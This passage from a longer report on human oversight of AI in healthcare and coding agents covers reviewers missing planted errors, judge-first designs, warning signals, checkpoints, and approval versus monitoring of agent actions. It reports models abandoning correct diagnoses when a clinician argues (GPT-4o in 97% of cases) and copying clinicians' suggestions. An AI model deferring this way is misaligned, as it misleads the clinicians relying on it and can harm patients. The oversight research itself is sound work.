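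Another reason omissions are hard to catch is that nothing on the page points to them. A reviewer might notice a wrong dose while reading, but has to think of a missing warning independently. In the study by Biro and colleagues, one reply gave advice about stomach viruses that may have been sensible for a child who had one, but it failed to consider diabetic ketoacidosis. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged it, according to Medical Economics.

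Omissions are also common in notes written by AI. O'Kane and colleagues cite research that found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in such notes, and omissions affecting 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Of the hallucinations, 44% could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. That is roughly six serious hallucinations per 1,000 note sentences and six serious omissions per 1,000 transcript sentences. A transcript usually has many more sentences than its note, so serious omissions probably outnumber serious hallucinations.

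Whether reviewers catch an error seems to depend more on how well it blends in than on whether it adds something or leaves something out. When the physicians signed their dictated notes, they corrected a net 41% of misheard words, 24% of the places where words were missing, and 18% of the places where the software had added words. These additions were often very small. In one note, the software inserted "no" before "distal biliary obstruction", which reversed the finding. The additions that emergency doctors caught so well were statements with no support in the record, which are easier to notice than a two-letter word.

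Reviewers can miss an omission when the remaining text looks correct. One physician dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", leaving an order to give the drug every four hours. The transcriptionist missed the change and the physician signed the order.

Reviewers probably also miss errors because errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, and that complacency grows as a system becomes more reliable. This is plausible and fits what Bainbridge wrote about people who monitor machines. Each improvement to the system may therefore make reviewers less likely to notice the errors that remain. The number of errors they miss can still fall, but by a smaller proportion than the number the model makes. If a better model makes half as many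 errors and the catch rate drops from 60% to 40%, reviewers miss 30 errors for every 40 they missed before.

### Why experts miss them

Medical Economics lists several explanations from the study by Biro and colleagues. Physicians may trust the tool too much, or assume that its answer matches the one they would have given. Once they have read a reasonable answer, they may find it hard to think of another diagnosis. Many are also tired and overloaded. These explanations are suggestions, because the study recorded which drafts the physicians sent but not what they were thinking.

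The two explanations imply different things about who is at fault. A physician who never reads the draft closely could catch more errors by paying attention. That may not help a physician who reads closely but starts from the draft's conclusion, because the draft has already shaped the search for mistakes. The mammogram experiment looks more like the second case. The radiologists knew they were there to judge images, but a number beside the image still changed their scores.

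Checking can also take more work than the reviewer has time for. Ashoo divides the verification of an AI answer into three steps: confirming first that the cited sources exist and contain the claimed information, then that the system interpreted them correctly, and finally that the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. Following a citation is quick, but judging whether a study excluded similar patients takes much longer, and the last step can amount to working out the answer from scratch. A recommendation can be wrong even if every citation is accurate, but a reviewer under pressure will naturally check the citations and trust the rest.

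Trust and checking seem to be linked in ordinary practice. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 healthcare professionals at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, 56 of whom used tools such as ChatGPT for clinical documents at least once a week. Those who trusted the tools more reported checking a smaller share of the output, although the correlation was modest (−0.31). The survey doesn't show whether trust led people to check less or checking less gave them fewer reasons to lose trust.

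### From planted errors to daily practice

Planted-error studies are a good way to show that a failure can happen. Researchers give every reviewer the same known error and don't have to wait for a real one to harm a patient. These studies are also the only practical way to learn how people respond to dangerous errors that appear once in thousands of outputs.

These experiments are less useful for predicting what share of errors a working clinic will catch. Errors were far more frequent than most operators would tolerate. They appeared in 22% of the drafts that Biro and colleagues used, in 30% of the later mammogram suggestions and in half of the flawed set in the trial of AI-trained physicians. The hypothetical medication service has harmful errors in 2% of its answers. Reviewers who see a mistake in every fourth or fifth draft have good reason to become suspicious, so they may well catch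 a smaller share when only 2% of answers contain one. Participants also know they are being studied and have set time aside for the task.

Other differences work in the opposite direction. Physicians in a simulation can't harm a patient or lose their licence. They have also never met the person in the message, whereas a family doctor might remember that this child has diabetes. In a real clinic, physicians can also ignore a draft altogether. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI-drafted replies and had to edit nearly all of those they used.

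One of the larger live studies, by Tai-Seale and colleagues, covered 10,679 replies to patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. In examples from the study, they kept the drafts' pleasantries but changed the substance. This suggests that physicians were checking the drafts before sending them. But nobody in the study had a list of the drafts' errors, so it can't give a catch rate. The paediatric trial shows that reviewers can edit heavily and still have a poor catch rate for one type of error.

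Sánchez grades the evidence on automation bias more cautiously than most commentators do, calling it a "signal", the review's term for a finding that rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. Sánchez concludes that nobody has established how large or lasting the effect is. The size is indeed unknown, but the direction is harder to doubt, because radiologists, family doctors, junior clinicians and Kenyan clinic staff all accepted a good deal of wrong output, in experiments and in practice.

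In studies of real drafts, the people counting the errors also miss some. Zhou and colleagues had two trained annotators compare 33 notes with the reference transcripts. Together they found 329 errors, but only 171 appeared on both lists. Most of the rest were trivial wording changes, though 32 involved clinical information. If annotators overlook the same subtle errors that reviewers do, those errors are not counted and the measured catch rate is too high.

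In practice, reviewers also skip some of the reading. The regular users in Timișoara estimated that they checked 70.3% of AI outputs line by line before putting them into the record. The true figure could be lower, because people tend to overstate how carefully they check and fewer than half of those invited took part. Of these users, 64.3% had noticed at least one error that could have affected a patient, a figure that doesn't account for errors they missed.

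Even skilled reviewers correct fewer errors when they read only some of the answers closely. If the medication service's pharmacist approves all 1,000 answers but closely reads only 70% of them, and catches 60% of the errors in those, the pharmacist corrects about eight of the 20 harmful errors. Reading every answer closely would raise that to 12, but the approval log would look the same in both cases.

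## Aids that help a reviewer notice errors

A second opinion helps most when it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. At the hypothetical medication service, the pharmacist catches 12 of the day's 20 harmful errors and misses eight. Suppose a second pharmacist, who also catches 60%, reviews the same answers without knowing what the first one decided. If the two miss errors independently, the second catches about five of the remaining eight, leaving about three to reach patients. A second pharmacist who sees the first one's signature and skims might catch only one or two.

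The share of errors that escapes both reviews is the share the first reviewer misses multiplied by the share of those that the second also misses. The second reviewer's overall catch rate isn't enough to calculate the latter share. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors could together catch only 60%, if they miss the same ones, or as many as 100%, if they never miss the same one. Reviewers' misses are rarely fully independent, even when the reviewers never speak to each other, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch.

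When a pharmacist reviews an AI system's draft answer, their agreement is stronger evidence that the draft is correct if they worked out their own answer from the patient's question before reading the draft. A pharmacist who reads the draft first has already been influenced by its suggestion, as in the mammogram experiment.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The simplest way to get an independent judgement is to hide the draft until the reviewer has recorded an answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that interrupts quick acceptance of a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" have a similar purpose. It adds that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, which is a serious drawback for a pharmacist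 who would have to use one 240 times a shift.

*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that advises doctors to form their own assessment before consulting AI and asks developers to build that step into their software. The experiments provide mixed support for this advice.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Everyone read that the AI system had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had set its answers to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of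 the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own, while the other half answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's.

Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The group that judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall, and in the last block it scored 52%, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Every AI answer in that block was wrong and there were only two options, so the judge-first group's final answers matched the AI's on 48% of the recordings. Their unaided first answers had not become less accurate during the experiment, and on balance they changed right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's.

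But they had become less confident in those first answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to wrongly doubt themselves instead of the system. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned a decline in the system's reliability unprompted, and only 18 reported one when asked directly.

The 12.5-point gap in the last block is weak evidence that judging first does harm. Each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so the margin of error is about 14 points either way. The stronger finding is that recording an answer did not make people stand by it. Most real systems fail less abruptly than this one, and a doctor would normally know more about the patient.

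A larger experiment had the opposite result. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomised 240 trainee teachers in China to judge first, see the AI's recommendation first, or work without AI. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement. When the advice was misleading, the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason were about 1.9 times as high in the judge-first group as in the group that saw the advice first. The judge-first group was also much less likely to copy the bad recommendation in full.

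These participants were students, and an expert panel had decided which answers were right, so the result may not carry over to experienced reviewers. But the task may also explain part of the difference. Yan's participants had written evidence to return to and had already committed to a reason. The heart-sound participants could replay the recording, but had little except their own hearing to check a system they believed was 96% accurate. Neither experiment tested this explanation. If it is right, a pharmacist should record a reason along with the dose. *AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions three other forcing designs that did not reduce bias among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs did worst with participants less inclined to effortful thinking.

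Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer may also do worse when the AI is right. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the analysis and revising. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with a plausible range of about 1 to 16.

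This trial did not plant errors, and the AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians usually gained by following it. Among those who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis improved the diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases and made them worse in 12. There may be a similar trade-off in Yan, where the judge-first group did slightly worse when the advice was good, though that difference could be due to chance. For sign-off, the value of judging first depends on how often the draft is wrong and how much damage a wrong draft does.

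### When the AI sees the reviewer's opinion first

A reviewer's answer can also influence the AI's, for example when a pharmacist who is unsure of a dose tells the AI what they would give and asks whether it agrees. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had answered first. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently. A physician who gets the same three diagnoses back may take them as independent support when the AI has partly copied them.

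Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how reasoning supplied with a case can improve or worsen a model's diagnoses. They tested eight models, some at several reasoning settings, for a total of 21 versions, on 61 published hospital cases. Each version received a case alone, then with an expert's reasoning, and separately with reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis. The expert's reasoning raised the share of runs in which the model listed the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 points, partly because models copied the answer from the expert's list. The misleading reasoning lowered that share by an average of 5.4 points, with drops ranging from none for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting to 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

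The misleading input also proposed harmful next steps, which clinicians had graded by severity. Over 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 11%.

A related problem appeared when a simulated clinician argued with the models about a diagnosis. GPT-4o switched every time the clinician argued for the right diagnosis against its wrong one, but it also switched 97% of the time when its diagnosis was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Its agreement was therefore almost useless as a second opinion. GPT-5 with reasoning turned on gave up a right diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but it accepted a valid correction only 26% to 28% of the time. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

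Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average, this reduced the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps. Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning restored most or all of the lost accuracy in the three models tested, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

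An obvious remedy is for the reviewer to keep their opinion from the AI until it has answered. The pharmacist can still judge first, because the software can record that judgement without showing it to the model. Bihorac suggests that hospitals buying a diagnostic tool ask for a demonstration in which the physician and the AI each record an impression before seeing the other's, and then ask to see what happens when the two disagree.

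### Warning signals

Judging first takes the same effort for every draft. A warning signal instead tells the reviewer which drafts deserve more suspicion.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, posted June 2026) reports a randomised trial of one such aid. In the trial, 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each case.

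According to the trial plan on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light's color depends on how confident three models are, on average, in the recommendation. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. The three models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which is also the model under review, so at most two of the raters are independent of it.

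Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small or substantial. In the earlier trial of AI-trained physicians, flawed recommendations lowered scores by 11.6 points, so a gain of 7.6 looks worthwhile, although the two trials used different designs. Because the physicians saw both cues together, it is unclear how much of the effect came from the traffic light and how much from the reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes. As in the earlier trial, the score measures overall accuracy, not the share of errors that physicians caught.

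The planted errors may have made the light look better than it would be in practice. GPT-5.1 has a fair chance of flagging a mistake that a researcher put into its recommendation, but it is less likely to flag its own. Other models may miss it too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Models that graded less accurate models scored them too high because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

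Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful reason to call in an expert, who may be able to tell which model is right, but agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is safe. Flagging disagreement can help even if it misses many errors, whereas marking an answer as safe may do harm if the reviewer then reads it less carefully.

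### Links from statements to their sources

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify. Linking each statement in the output to its source passage makes checking quicker.

NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, added such links after a disappointing result. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) studied summaries of patients' hospital stays. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot covering 100 admissions, in which junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI's summaries than of the physician-written ones, even though senior physicians who reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies in the AI's. Every fact in an AI summary now links to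 the original clinical note. Because the hospital added the links after the study, its results cannot show whether they help.

The best indirect evidence that links help is that transcriptionists who could compare a draft with the recording caught a high share of errors. Trials of explanations also offer indirect support. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. Bihorac describes a 2023 experiment in which biased AI predictions lowered 457 clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to recover the loss. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that, in an experiment with 101 radiologists, explanations with step-by-step reasoning improved diagnoses most, while those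 that listed possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice.

A source link has an advantage over all of these because it can lead to something the system did not write, while an explanation comes from the system that may have made the mistake. But the link has to lead to a source that would expose the mistake. In the metformin mix-up, that source is the patient's own words. A link to the metformin reference page would only make the wrong answer look well supported.

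Links also do little to help reviewers notice omissions, since a missing warning has no text to attach a link to. Software could help by highlighting anything in the record that the draft did not use, such as a second medicine or a kidney test. This would produce false alarms, because a good summary leaves out most of the record.

### Planted test errors

These aids don't measure whether an operator's own reviewers are catching errors. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes planting known errors in the material under review, measuring how many the reviewers catch, and setting thresholds at which the machine must defer. The article is a commentary on the heart-sound experiment and reports no trial of the idea. But researchers already use planted errors to measure catch rates in simulations, so the method clearly works as a measurement, though it is less certain that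 it makes reviewers more attentive.

The medication service could plant ten faulty answers a day in the pharmacist's queue. The software would have to block any that the pharmacist approved. If the pharmacist caught 60 of the 100 errors planted over ten days, the true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably lie between 50% and 69%. The planted errors would also raise the share of faulty answers from 2% to about 3%, which might keep the pharmacist slightly more alert.

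Planted errors measure reviewers' performance well only if the errors resemble the mistakes the system really makes, including omissions. A pharmacist who stops every tenfold overdose may still not notice that a warning is missing. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors. If managers use the results to punish people, reviewers have a reason to reject good answers to be safe, so the service should also count unnecessary corrections.

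### Which aids have trial evidence

Of these aids, warning signals have the most encouraging evidence, but it comes from a single trial with planted errors. One experiment with trainee teachers supports judging first, but the heart-sound experiment, which is closer to clinical review, does not. The case for source links and planted test errors rests on reasoning and indirect evidence. So does the case that hiding the reviewer's opinion from the AI would help patients, because Lopez and colleagues tested models on written cases with simulated clinicians.

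The lack of a trial matters less for source links than it would for a traffic light, because a link that nobody opens does little harm, while a misleading green light could persuade a reviewer to approve a bad answer. An operator that plants test errors can run its own trial by switching an aid on for a random half of them. To detect an improvement in the catch rate from 60% to 75% with reasonable confidence, the medication service would need about 300 planted errors, half with the aid and half without, which would take 30 days at ten a day.

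## Review and correction while the work is under way

A checkpoint would let the pharmacist catch the metronidazole mix-up before the software looked anything up. The medication service would show the pharmacist the patient's question beside the drug name the software had extracted, "metformin", and wait for confirmation. The comparison takes a few seconds, and the mistake is easier to see there than in a well-written paragraph about wine and diabetes.

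How much this helps depends on which errors sign-off would have caught anyway. Suppose five of the day's 20 harmful errors begin with a misread drug, and the pharmacist corrects four of them at the checkpoint. If sign-off would have missed all five, because each draft agrees with its reference page, the checkpoint cuts the number of escaped errors from eight to four. If sign-off would have caught all five, the number stays at eight.

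### Placing a checkpoint

A checkpoint belongs after a decision that much of the later work depends on, and before anyone acts on that decision. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, learned how short the time between the two can be when it built AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes the tool's design in detail. A clinician does the work and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, reviews it, which reverses the usual roles.

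Penda first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient by then, and taking them back was uncomfortable. Running the check too early produced comments on unfinished notes. Penda decided to run it whenever the clinician left certain parts of the electronic record, such as the notes, diagnosis or medicines. This needed a fix, because dismissing an alert about one part of the record counted as leaving the part the clinician was now typing in, which triggered a check of half-written notes and another alert.

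Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Changing the screen layout could not help them, so Penda coached them to type their notes during the visit.

At a checkpoint, the reviewer needs to see the decision and the evidence available when the system made it, preferably with the evidence in its original form. The reviewer needs less material than at sign-off because the question is narrower. Reviewers who are asked to do too much learn to ignore the checkpoint. AI Consult at first interrupted clinicians about gaps in the patient's history that were reasonable to point out, but there were too many to act on, so Penda had to relax the threshold. The final version had three levels: a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician could ignore, and a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge. Penda added the tick because clinicians had been waiting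 to see whether a warning would appear.

The software then has to apply the correction to the rest of the task. When the pharmacist changes "metformin" to "metronidazole", the software should discard everything it derived from the wrong name and run those steps again. If it only adds the correction to its working notes and keeps the metformin page, the next draft may mix facts about the two drugs. Rerunning the steps works only if they have not yet had an effect outside the software, such as the patient swallowing the wrong tablet.

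### Harmful steps on the way to a right answer

When steps have effects of their own, checking only the final answer can miss serious harm. A system might fail to recommend a drug that prevents clots on the first day of a hospital stay, then correctly diagnose a heart condition on the third. A reviewer who looked only at the diagnosis would approve the system's work despite the earlier failure.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, measured how often this happens, using a procedure called ClinTraj. They used 300 cases: 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from an American hospital database called MIMIC-IV, and 108 teaching cases from a public collection called ASCENT. They replayed each case in stages, with 1,298 checkpoints in all. At each checkpoint, an AI system received the test results and other findings available by then, along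 with its own earlier decisions, but not what the real doctors thought or planned. It then had to recommend tests, treatment, and whether to keep the patient in hospital. At the last checkpoint, it also gave a final diagnosis.

The researchers used seven systems for the Chinese admissions, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to a small medical model with 7 billion parameters. For the other two sets, they used four that they could run on their own computers.

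Chen and colleagues rated the potential harm of each decision from 0 (none) to 3 (severe) and classed decisions rated 2 or above as potentially unsafe. A rating of 2 means a credible risk of clinically significant harm, such as a delayed diagnosis or an avoidable deterioration. An AI judge rated every decision, but it was much harsher than clinicians, marking 50% of decisions as potentially unsafe compared with 23.5% under the physicians' standard. To calibrate the rates, three people with clinical backgrounds independently rated every decision in a sample of 300 complete runs, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. The researchers then weighted the sample to represent all 1,289 runs.

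In the Chinese admissions, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one potentially unsafe decision, with a plausible range of 43% to 67%. The share was 76.2% for the American admissions and 39.6% for the teaching cases. The most common failure was omitting an urgent action, which made up 42% of the faults physicians identified in the Chinese cases. A checkpoint may help with omissions because the reviewer can ask at a set time what should have happened by then.

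The 55.2% is higher than a rate for single decisions would be because each patient's stay involves several. If one decision in four were potentially unsafe and the errors were independent, 68% of stays with four decisions would contain at least one. Some weak models also raise the average. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest system in the study, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those runs still included a potentially unsafe decision.

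The raters judged what could have happened if someone had followed the advice, but no patient received any of it. They also knew the final diagnosis, which can make an earlier decision look more careless than it was, although they were told to judge it on the evidence available at the time. They still often disagreed about harm. Chen and colleagues give no comparable rate for the doctors who treated these patients, so we can't tell from the study whether the systems were more dangerous than ordinary care.

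Another comparison supports the main point without depending on the exact rate of harm. Chen and colleagues gave five of the systems the complete record of each Chinese case from the start, including results that did not yet exist when the early decisions were due. The share of acceptable final diagnoses stayed at about 78%, so someone who saw only those diagnoses could not have told these runs from the original ones. But by the AI judge's ratings, the share of runs with a clinically unacceptable decision along the way rose from 55% to 89%. The systems used future results to justify what they recommended at admission.

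The study is evidence against judging a system by its final diagnoses, and against relying on a single approval at the end of a long task. It is not evidence against sign-off on every order, because in an ordinary hospital a doctor has to approve each test and treatment, and would see the missing drug on the first day. The study matters less for the medication service, whose intermediate decisions never reach the patient. A faulty intermediate decision there does no harm if the final answer is right, though the same fault may later produce a wrong answer.

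### What a correction does to the rest of the task

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens after a reviewer steps in. They stopped each run at its first serious error and continued it from that point in four ways, keeping everything else the same. In one version, the system got no feedback, and in another it was told only that its decision "was not accepted" and that it should reconsider. In the other two, it received a correction that identified the problem, gave the right action and explained why, once as a structured form and once as ordinary prose. Clinicians rated 150 of these events without knowing which continuation was which.

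| Feedback after the error | Error gone at the next checkpoint | New potentially unsafe decision within two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Reasoned correction (structured) | 73.6% | 30.2% |

A bare rejection worked almost no better than no feedback, which counts against review screens that offer only "approve" and "reject". The reasoned correction worked about equally well in both formats, so the content made the difference, not the format. A checkpoint should therefore let the reviewer say what is wrong and why.

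In the last column, new unsafe decisions unrelated to the original error were 10.5 percentage points more common after a reasoned correction than after a bare rejection, with a plausible range of 2 to 19. This result is harder to explain than the others. Only 39.6% of the corrected runs fixed the error, made a defensible next decision and avoided new unsafe decisions for two checkpoints.

Chen and colleagues suspect that corrections become outdated, because each one suits the evidence available on the day of the error and the system may carry its framing forward after new results arrive. Some of their data fit this explanation. Claims that the newer evidence did not support made up 21% of the new unsafe problems after a reasoned correction and 13% after a bare rejection. Such claims account for only about a third of the extra problems after reasoned corrections, so most of the increase has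 some other cause. A sensible precaution is to store each correction with the facts it relied on and ask the reviewer to recheck it when those facts change.

A language model, not a physician, drafted the corrections from the faulty decision, the evidence available at the time and the AI judge's description of the error. The clinical raters considered 72% of the corrections fully valid and thought that 9% introduced a new risk. They confirmed an error in only 84 of the 150 original decisions, so many corrections addressed something they did not clearly regard as wrong. Among those 84 decisions, reasoned corrections had a slightly larger advantage in fixing the error, at 54 points, and the gap in new unsafe decisions was about the same.

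The model that drafted the corrections was also given the location of the error by the judge, whereas a human reviewer has to notice the error first. If a reviewer noticed 60% of first errors and explained each one, and the rest went uncorrected, about 54% of errors would be gone by the next checkpoint, compared with 24% without review. That is a worthwhile gain, but well short of 73.6%.

A replay also can't show how a patient would have responded. The record is fixed, so if the system orders a test that the real doctors didn't, no result comes back, even if the test was sensible. If the system wrongly stops a medicine, the replayed patient doesn't get worse, because the real patient kept taking it. So the study cannot show that a correction would have prevented any injury, or that the new unsafe decisions would have caused one.

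### Checks during a clinic visit

AI Consult provides evidence from live care, although in this case the AI checks the human's work. In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of its 15 Nairobi clinics. For the others, it ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits.

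In the main period of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (plausible range 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Many errors remained. These figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

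The checks did little on their own. During the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could easily be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool finished 35% to 40% of their visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, appointed respected colleagues to promote it, and told each clinician how their record of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among those without it. Korom and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement came from the better software and how much from the coaching.

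The clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which any part of the record was red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool and hardly changed in the other group. A reviewer at the end of the process could teach the same lessons, but feedback within seconds of a decision probably makes it easier to connect a mistake with its cause.

The findings warrant caution, partly because OpenAI made the model, paid for the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. The raters saw only the written record, not the patient, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than it improves care. The raters also found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the last check of the diagnosis was green. Clinicians may also follow bad advice, as the Kenyan clinicians did when they adopted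 most of an AI system's harmful recommendations.

Reducing clinicians' errors has not yet measurably improved patients' health. Agweyu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to ReachMD. Clinicians with the tool did make better decisions, as NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, and Epocrates notes that detecting a modest benefit would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial therefore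 cannot rule out a small benefit or a small harm.

### Approving an agent's actions or watching them

AI agents raise the same problem as the hospital stay because they act before the work is finished. An operator can require a person to approve every action before it runs, or let the agent run while a person watches and interrupts when something looks wrong.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in strategy from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed.

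That reading is plausible, but interruptions would rise with experience even if people were paying no more attention. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, but someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt it. Anthropic did not measure how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

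There is better evidence that requiring a person to approve every action works badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run an action. Most of those actions are probably safe, so the rate alone proves little. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers do programming work in a test environment, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

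The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers protecting their own files may do better. Anthropic also sells the product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. But the gap is very wide, and Bainbridge's account of monitoring would predict the decline over a session. People blocked only six dangerous commands that the automated check had allowed. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone, but would have required a person to approve every action.

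In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default on most of its subscription plans, though it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, but it does not verify that the program the agent is writing will calculate the right dose.

People seem more willing to review plans than individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its individual actions. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but a person can also judge a plan as a whole and correct it easily, because no work has been done yet. An operator could require approval for the plan and any irreversible action, and leave the rest to automated checks and occasional watching. Anthropic estimates, using Claude's own classifications,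 that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API appear to be irreversible, so requiring approval for those would mean about eight requests per 1,000 actions.

People cannot watch attentively for 45 minutes when little happens. Most of Claude Code's turns last under a minute, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes. The agent can partly compensate by stopping to ask questions, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Stopping when it is unsure brings in a person where they are likely to be useful, but the agent will not stop when it is confident and wrong, for example if it has misread a drug name.

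### Grading the steps in training

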